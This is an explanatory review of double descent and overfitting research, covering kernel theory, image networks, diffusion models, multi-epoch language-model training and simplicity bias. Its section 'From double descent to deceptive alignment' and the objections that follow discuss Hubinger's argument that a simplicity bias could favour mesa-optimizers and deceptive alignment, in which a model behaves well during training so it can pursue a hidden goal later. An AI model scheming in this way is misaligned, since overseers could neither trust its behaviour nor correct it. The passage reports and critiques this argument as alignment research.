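The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics and treats the kernel's features as random Gaussian variables. Mallinar and colleagues say researchers should check this assumption for each kernel. In their simulations with pure-noise labels, the Gaussian and Laplace kernels behaved as predicted, and adding a ridge penalty to the Gaussian kernel made it benign.

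### What happened when the networks were real

Their main experiment used a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped a share of the training labels, trained the network until it fitted them all, and repeated this with larger training sets. As the training set grew, the error on correctly labelled test images settled at a level that depended on the share of flipped labels, whereas benign overfitting would have brought it towards zero. Networks trained on all ten classes showed the same pattern, as did a three-layer network on an artificial task in which the correct label was the same for every input.

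In these classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of test error. The kernel calculation for regression usually gives a much smaller ratio of added error to noise, and Mallinar and colleagues suggest that classification may be more sensitive to noise. This difference is a reason to trust the kernel theory more for the category of overfitting than for how much overfitting raises test error.

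The experiments can't reach the limit of infinite data, so they are better evidence that noise does lasting harm at realistic sample sizes than that the harm never vanishes. In one of the benign cases that Bartlett and colleagues describe, the harm shrinks only as 1/ln n, which could be hard to distinguish from a plateau at the available sample sizes. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most and leave open whether networks overfit benignly on some other tasks.

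With training stopped at the best moment, Wide ResNets learning to tell 0 from 1 in photographs of house numbers approached zero test error as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. The same networks trained to interpolation were tempered. A ReLU network trained on noisy labels whose true mean was always 1 showed the change within a single run. Its test error quickly came close to the best possible value, began to rise once training error fell below the noise level, and ended at a higher plateau without a second descent. The early-stopped networks predicted well because they hadn't yet fitted the noise, so they are not examples of benign overfitting as the linear theory defines it.

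These results are consistent with those of Bartlett and colleagues, because the two groups take different limits. In the linear theory, benign overfitting is common when the dimension grows faster than the sample size, so each larger sample comes from a new problem with more dimensions. Mallinar and colleagues keep the problem fixed and only add examples. Where both groups study a fixed, infinite set of eigenvalues, they agree on the narrow condition for benign overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues also show that overfitting is tempered for the power laws that Bartlett and colleagues had found not to be benign.

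Keeping the dimension fixed as the sample grows is more realistic for most tasks, since collecting more photographs doesn't add pixels to each one. But a real dataset has one size and one dimension, and in kernel regression overfitting does less harm as the dimension rises. Tempered overfitting can therefore be nearly as harmless as benign overfitting in a high-dimensional problem.

### Proofs for nonlinear networks

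Existing proofs for nonlinear networks also depend on dimension. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett proved in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can fit noisy labels exactly and still classify new examples almost as well as possible. But the proof assumes that a linear rule generates the data before the noise is added. Mallinar and colleagues note that it also requires the number of training examples to be roughly equal to or less than the number of input dimensions.

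At the other extreme, *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies one-dimensional inputs. It considers the network with the smallest weights among all two-layer ReLU networks that fit the data exactly. This network's overfitting is tempered when measured by absolute error but catastrophic when measured by squared error. Both can be true only if the errors become enormous on a shrinking share of inputs, since squaring increases the influence of large errors. A network's place in the three-way classification can therefore depend on the error measure.

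*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) covers deep networks without requiring very high or very low dimension. Its networks have on-off units and weights with only two possible values. If a small network of this kind generates the labels and noise then flips a fraction ε of them, the smallest network that fits everything has tempered overfitting. So do most larger networks drawn at random from those that fit. The proof depends on how cheaply a network can memorize the flipped labels. For N examples, it takes about N·H(ε) weights, where

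$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With 10 percent of labels flipped, that is about 0.47 weights per example. These results concern the smallest network or a random one, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find either.

A more recent paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), gives conditions under which the deep network with the smallest weights that fits the data is stable, meaning that changing one training example barely changes its predictions. Such stability implies a small gap between training and test error. The proof assumes that the network contains a stable sub-network and that at least one layer acts strongly in only a few directions. Without such a layer, the whole network may be unstable even if the sub-network is stable. Both properties are worth measuring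 in trained networks, but the paper doesn't prove that training produces them. It also doesn't prove that training finds the smallest weights, which training does find in linear regression.

### A predictable peak with malign overfitting

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, give a recent test of how far the linear theory extends. Developers train them by adding random noise to images and having a network predict the noise, which is a regression problem. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) gave each of n images m fixed patterns of noise, so the network had nmd numbers to predict, where d is the number of pixels per image.

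They first solved a random-feature model with p features, similar to the one Belkin and colleagues used. Test loss falls until p is about n, then rises to a peak at p = nm, where the number of adjustable parameters equals the number of targets. It then falls again, but only to a plateau above its earlier minimum.

Urfin and colleagues then trained U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale portraits. U-Nets are a standard architecture for this task. The peak again appeared at roughly nmd parameters, or about 17 million for 2,048 images with eight noise patterns each. Urfin and colleagues don't expect such a close match in general, because U-Nets reuse weights across an image and the targets are strongly correlated.

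The overfitting is called malign because a better fit leads the model towards the wrong function. With many noise patterns per image, the function that minimizes the training loss moves every noisy input towards the training images, so a generator that used it would reproduce those images. Past the peak, variance falls as it does in ordinary regression, but bias keeps growing and then stays high. With one noise pattern per image, the random-feature model's second descent goes below the first, but two patterns are enough to make the overfitting harmful.

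In practice, a network sees each image with a new noise pattern on every pass, which can mean about 2,000 patterns per image. With that many patterns, test loss peaks only at enormous model sizes, so developers see only the rise before the peak. With early stopping, the U-Nets' test loss had no peak and fell steadily as model size increased, although a standard measure of image quality still had a peak. The study used one dataset and models far smaller than the best current ones.

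Mixed training data can also add peaks. In *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a linear random-feature model trained on data from several sources with the same true relation but inputs of very different scales, as when two hospitals record a measurement in different units. With two sources and more input dimensions than examples, test error peaks when the number of features reaches the number of examples from the larger-scale source, and again when it reaches the total number of examples. Each further source can add another peak, even without label noise. They report the same behaviour in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Many large training sets combine data from different sources, so a single interpolation threshold may be too simple a picture even for linear models.

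### Language models and repeated text

Developers have usually trained large language models on each piece of text about once, which has mostly kept the models away from the interpolation threshold. Each update uses new text, so the model has little chance to fit the noise in any particular passage. This is probably the simplest reason why scaling studies, which measure how loss changes with model size and data, show no double descent peak.

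Jeffares and van der Schaar credit regularization instead. They note that double descent is also generally absent from scaling studies of vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to images. They conclude that double descent is largely irrelevant in practice, and that researchers should use it to test broad theories of learning rather than study it for its own sake. They still think it has prompted useful work, including new measures of model complexity.

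Single-pass training may not last, because the supply of good text may not keep up with computing power. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained Transformers repeatedly on the same 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. At a fixed model size, the loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum sooner, after 6 epochs for the largest and 21 for the smallest. Held-out loss showed no second descent, but the runs lasted only up to about 100 epochs, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues had trained their image networks for 4,000.

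To explain the rise, Yang and colleagues analysed a random-feature model trained repeatedly on the same examples. When it has exactly as many features as examples, part of its test error grows with the square root of training time, even if the labels have no noise. Away from that threshold, the growth stops. The growing part is variance, so averaging E models with different random features divides it by E.

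Averaging also helped the language models. Four models averaged together had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width with the same training budget (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and late in training their loss rose less. The link to the theory is only qualitative, because the theory's random features never change during training and nobody has established how its numbers of features and examples correspond to a Transformer's parameters and tokens.

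Double descent did appear in a much larger set of experiments on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained about 24,000 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of epochs. Held-out loss eventually rose for every model size and amount of text. For a fixed amount of text, the best loss reached first improved with model size and then got worse, whereas larger models generally reached a lower minimum in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different training objectives and ranges of model size, so their results may not conflict.

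A minority of the runs, all long, showed double descent. Ni and colleagues cut off the second peak from these runs before fitting a formula for the loss, because the formula can describe only one descent. Under the formula, a model with 10 billion parameters could train for about 1,100 epochs on a trillion tokens before its loss rose, though they warn that the fit tends to overestimate the best number of epochs. Since the fit leaves out the second peak, developers can't use it to judge whether training through the rise would ever help.

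## Do larger networks learn simpler solutions, and what would that mean for alignment?

Beyond the interpolation threshold, larger and smaller networks both fit their training data exactly. If the larger one predicts better on new data, training must have found a better function among those that fit. Belkin and colleagues suggested that larger models find simpler functions, with smaller norms. But "simple" can mean smooth, insensitive to label noise or short to describe, and a function can be simple in one of these senses but not another. Explaining the peak in test error near the threshold may also leave open why networks predict well on real data.

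### A soft preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent and benign overfitting are neither mysterious nor special to neural networks. On this view, a model needs enough flexibility to fit anything, plus a soft preference for simple functions that makes complicated ones costly without ruling them out. A polynomial in x with many powers gives an example, if training minimizes

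$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The penalty on the coefficient w_j grows with the power j, so the polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one and uses high powers only when the data require them. With powers up to 150, it gives reasonable fits to structured data and can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls this benign overfitting, a looser use of the term than in the linear theory.

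Zhang and colleagues had concluded from their random-label experiment that researchers needed to rethink generalization, because no known formal measure made such large networks simple. They repeated this view in 2021. Wilson replies that a suitable measure has existed for decades. Give every possible function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For an error measure between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, the countable-hypothesis bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

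$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here R is the expected test error and R̂ is the training error. The bound depends on the weight of the function that training found, not on the total number of functions, so it doesn't penalize a network for being able to fit random labels.

Wilson weights functions by compressibility, giving each function h a prior weight P(h) of about 2^(−K). Here K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute K in general, but the size of any compressed file that stores the network gives an upper limit. If the file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

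With 50,000 training images and 95 percent confidence, the bound adds about 24 percentage points to the training error for a network stored in a one-kilobyte file, and about 75 for a ten-kilobyte file. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs at least 166,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes, which adds more than 100 points. The bound therefore distinguishes learning from memorization, as Zhang and colleagues require of any proposed measure.

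Wilson cites a result from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) as evidence that such bounds can be tight. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, they report an upper limit of 16.6 percent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the countable-hypothesis bound to distributions over functions. The group trained networks within a small random subspace of the weights, rounded the result to a few learned values and compressed it.

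The 16.6 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network on part of the data, then counted only the bits needed to describe later changes to it and measured its error on the rest of the data. The network hardly changed after the first stage, so the bound amounted to checking a finished network on held-out images. They write that such a result is "no explanation for generalization at all". When they counted all the learning, the bound was 58.2 percent, which is better than the 90 percent error of guessing but far above the error of a good CIFAR-10 network. It also applies only to the compressed network.

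### Do larger networks compress better?

Wilson's explanation of the second descent also requires larger networks to be more compressible, and the evidence for this is mixed. Wilson lists the paper by Lotfi and colleagues among those whose bounds get tighter as parameters are added. But Lotfi and colleagues report that their bounds favour models with fewer parameters, even though larger models tend to generalize better. They suggest that better compression methods might reverse this result.

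Better support comes from Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. They measured the curvature of the training loss in each direction around the trained weights. If these curvatures are λᵢ and z is a positive constant, the effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

A sharply curved direction counts as nearly 1 and a flat one as nearly 0, so the sum estimates how many directions the data determine. Among ResNet18s with near-zero training loss on CIFAR-100, wider networks had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss. But width alone was not enough, because wide but shallow networks had high effective dimensionality and overfitted. The measure depends on how the network's weights are scaled, so Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterization.

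Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks would tend to learn compressible solutions. One suggestion is that flat solutions take up a larger share of the space of weights as parameters are added, so training is more likely to find one. In support, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit the data. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If this is right, the tendency comes mainly from the architecture and less from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method.

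Wilson's account addresses good prediction on real data, because the bound guarantees low test error for any sufficiently compressible function that fits the training data. But this explanation assumes that training finds such a function, and why it does is a large part of what needs explaining.

### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues argue that the second descent looks strange only because the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. Their alternative applies to any model whose prediction at x is a weighted sum of the n training labels, ŝ(x)·y. Averaged over a set of m inputs, the effective number of parameters is

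$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|\hat s(x_j)\|^2$$

Label noise with variance σ² gives a prediction a variance of σ²‖ŝ(x)‖², so the number of effective parameters reflects how much of the noise reaches the predictions. A k-nearest-neighbour average gives each of k labels a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. An interpolating model always has n effective parameters on the training set but can have far fewer on new inputs.

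For the linear model with n = 100 examples and independent features, the count on new inputs equals n times the error from noise when σ² = 1. It is 1,000 for 90 features, about 1,111 for 110 features and 11 for 1,000 features. The largest model is by far the simplest by this measure, so plotting test error against the count moves the second descent back to the left and restores the U-shaped curve.

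The same calculation shows a weakness, since the effective count here is just one part of the test error multiplied by a constant. Allerbo and Schön object that a measure tied to test error in this way can't, by construction, show double descent. The model with 1,000 features has a low count but loses most of the signal, so a low count doesn't mean that a model predicts well.

Allerbo and Schön measure a model's complexity without using its error. Their measure is one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs, so a model is complex if it represents different inputs in unrelated ways. Under this measure, double descent remained for random Fourier features and random forests. For small neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, test error peaked as hidden units were added. But the peak disappeared when error was plotted against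 their measure, because complexity eventually fell as the networks grew. Allerbo and Schön suggest that a high-capacity network can adapt to the data without becoming more complex than necessary.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the effective-parameter count to neural networks. They treated each training step as a small linear update and summed the updates. This let them approximate each prediction as a weighted sum of training labels plus a term from the starting weights. For networks with one hidden layer learning to tell cats from dogs, the count on training images kept rising with width, while the count on test images fell once width passed the threshold. Two different measures thus indicate that, at least among small networks, larger ones can learn less complex functions.

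### How much of the peak comes from using a single model?

The peak also depends on how predictions are made from the training data. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel compared networks trained by SGD with an approximate Bayesian average. A Bayesian average combines the predictions of all possible weight settings, counting each in proportion to its fit to the data and its prior probability. They approximated it using eight long runs of gradient descent with added noise.

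In one experiment, every CIFAR-10 label was random. A model can then do no better than giving each of the ten classes a probability of one-tenth, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. At width 14, near the peak, the networks trained by SGD had an average test loss of 8.659 nats because they made confident predictions about random labels. The Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303 nats, the same as the uniform prediction.

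This gap doesn't measure the benefit of averaging alone, because the Bayesian runs also used injected noise and a prior on the weights, both of which can discourage memorization. Averaging ordinary SGD networks is a cleaner test. With random labels, averaging 16 of them shrank the peak but didn't remove it. With 20 percent of labels randomized, the classification error of averages of 32 or 64 networks fell steadily with width. Cheng and Spiegel conclude that relying on a single fitted model contributes substantially to the peak, though they haven't shown that it is the dominant cause in every setting.

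A calculation for random-feature regression explains why averaging works. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the variance of a prediction by its sources, the random initial parameters P and the random training data D:

$$V = V_P + V_D + V_{PD}$$

V_P is the variance that remains after averaging over training sets, V_D is the variance that remains after averaging over initializations, and V_PD comes from the interaction between training set and initialization. Only V_PD becomes infinite at the threshold, so averaging over either many training sets or many initializations removes the peak. Earlier studies attributed the peak to initialization or to sampling, depending on the order in which they separated the two. Adlam and Pennington also found that bias falls steadily as width grows.

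These results explain the peak better than they explain good prediction on real data. With random labels, for example, even a perfect average predicts no better than chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise attributes double descent largely to variance.

### From double descent to deceptive alignment

In two 2019 posts, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* and *Inductive biases stick around*, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used double descent to argue that inductive biases still matter as models and datasets grow. The opposing view has some basis in Bayesian statistics, where enough data can make the influence of the prior negligible. Hubinger replied that a network beyond the threshold already has zero training error, so any further improvement must come from its inductive biases.

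Like Nakkiran and colleagues, Hubinger reasoned that very few models fit the training data exactly at the threshold, while more do beyond it, so SGD can select the one it is biased towards. If SGD is biased towards simplicity, then larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones. Hubinger didn't think this was literally true of Kolmogorov complexity, because trained weights contain a lot of noise. He suspected it was true of some "essential complexity" that leaves out the noise.

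Learned optimizers, also called mesa-optimizers, connect this question to AI safety. They are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one they were trained on. Hubinger describes them as "simple, compressed policies", so a preference for simplicity would favour them. It would also favour models that pursue a simple stand-in for the intended goal. Hubinger also says that strong simplicity biases could create an incentive for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue a different goal later.

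### Objections and replies

In the comments on *Inductive biases stick around*, samsamoa argued that double descent appears only when networks train far longer than necessary, and that early stopping removes it. Hubinger accepted this but said his broader point was that bigger models have better inductive biases. Samsamoa replied that capacity and inductive bias probably both improve smoothly across all model sizes. Early stopping doesn't always remove double descent; the ResNet18s on clean CIFAR-100 are one exception. Still, if Hubinger's broader point doesn't depend on the double descent peak, it needs other evidence, such as the complexity measurements described above.

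Rohin Shah thought that larger models are more complex, so if double descent implies the opposite, something strange must be going on with double descent. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their training data exactly, in which case the simplicity of interpolating models wouldn't matter. Language models that see most text only once have so far been consistent with that expectation. Shah added that the case for learned optimizers shouldn't depend on double descent, since humans are "underparameterized" in the same sense and still count as optimizers.

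Another problem is that weight decay acts at every training step and at every model size, so it isn't obvious why a preference for simplicity should matter only as a tiebreaker between exact fits. Hubinger thought it plausible that current training methods give too much weight to fitting the data and too little to the implicit prior. In linear regression without an explicit penalty, gradient descent's preference for short weight vectors does act only as a tiebreaker, since it has no effect when only one vector fits. Nobody has shown that SGD's preferences work the same way in deep networks.

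Another commenter, FactorialCode, asked whether double descent would also occur in a full Bayesian average or was an artifact of optimizing a single model. Cheng and Spiegel's experiments suggest it is largely an artifact. This doesn't refute Hubinger, because his own Bayesian illustration selects the single most probable hypothesis at each step. But it makes the peak weaker evidence about how simplicity changes with network size than he assumed.

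John Maxwell raised probably the most serious objection, that Hubinger's argument conflates smoothness with having a short description. A tall square wave is easy to describe but not smooth. Penalizing large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. The case for learned optimizers relies on short descriptions, since one general search procedure can replace many special rules, but SGD may only favour smoothness. Even if SGD finds compressible functions and learned optimizers are compressible, SGD might not find learned optimizers.

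Most of the evidence that larger networks are simpler measures the wrong kind of simplicity to answer Maxwell. Effective dimensionality measures flatness, and effective parameters measure sensitivity to noise. The compressed files of Lotfi and colleagues do measure description length, but their bounds favoured smaller models. Wilson, however, cites a 2024 study by Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity. That is more relevant, but it concerns the models' outputs, not the length of the procedure they have learned.

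Even a clear preference for short descriptions would not establish that scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative, is likely. Scheming is a much higher-level property than the ones these experiments measure. Researchers would also have to show that a scheming model has a shorter description than an honest one with the same training behaviour, or that training reaches the scheming model more easily.

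Hubinger narrowed his claim in the discussion. Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's concept of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger replied that double descent definitely supports the claim only for models that fit the same dataset exactly. He still thought larger models tend to be better at finding simple solutions. But he said a person's concept of a dog is probably more complicated than a classifier's, because a brain learns from far more data.

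### Memorized examples in a toy model

Researchers at Anthropic have used double descent for a different purpose, to study what memorization looks like inside a network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to compress inputs with 10,000 features into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

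Each feature was zero 99.9 percent of the time. Because features this sparse rarely occur together, a model can store more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

With few training examples, the two-dimensional model stored the examples themselves at the corners of a regular polygon. With many examples, it stored five of the underlying features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, its internal structure was messy and its test loss had a bump. The data had no label noise, but some error was unavoidable because the model had to compress 10,000 features into two numbers.

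This suggests that interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal parts represent, could explain overfitting simply as a network representing individual training examples instead of features that recur across examples. Henighan and colleagues expect this account to be too simple and leave open whether it applies to real networks.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the pattern, but his models needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with 5,000 in the original. When he varied how often features occurred, models began to learn a feature when it appeared about ten times in the training set. When he repeated a single example five times in a set of 30,000, the model stored that example alongside four general features, in place of the usual fifth.
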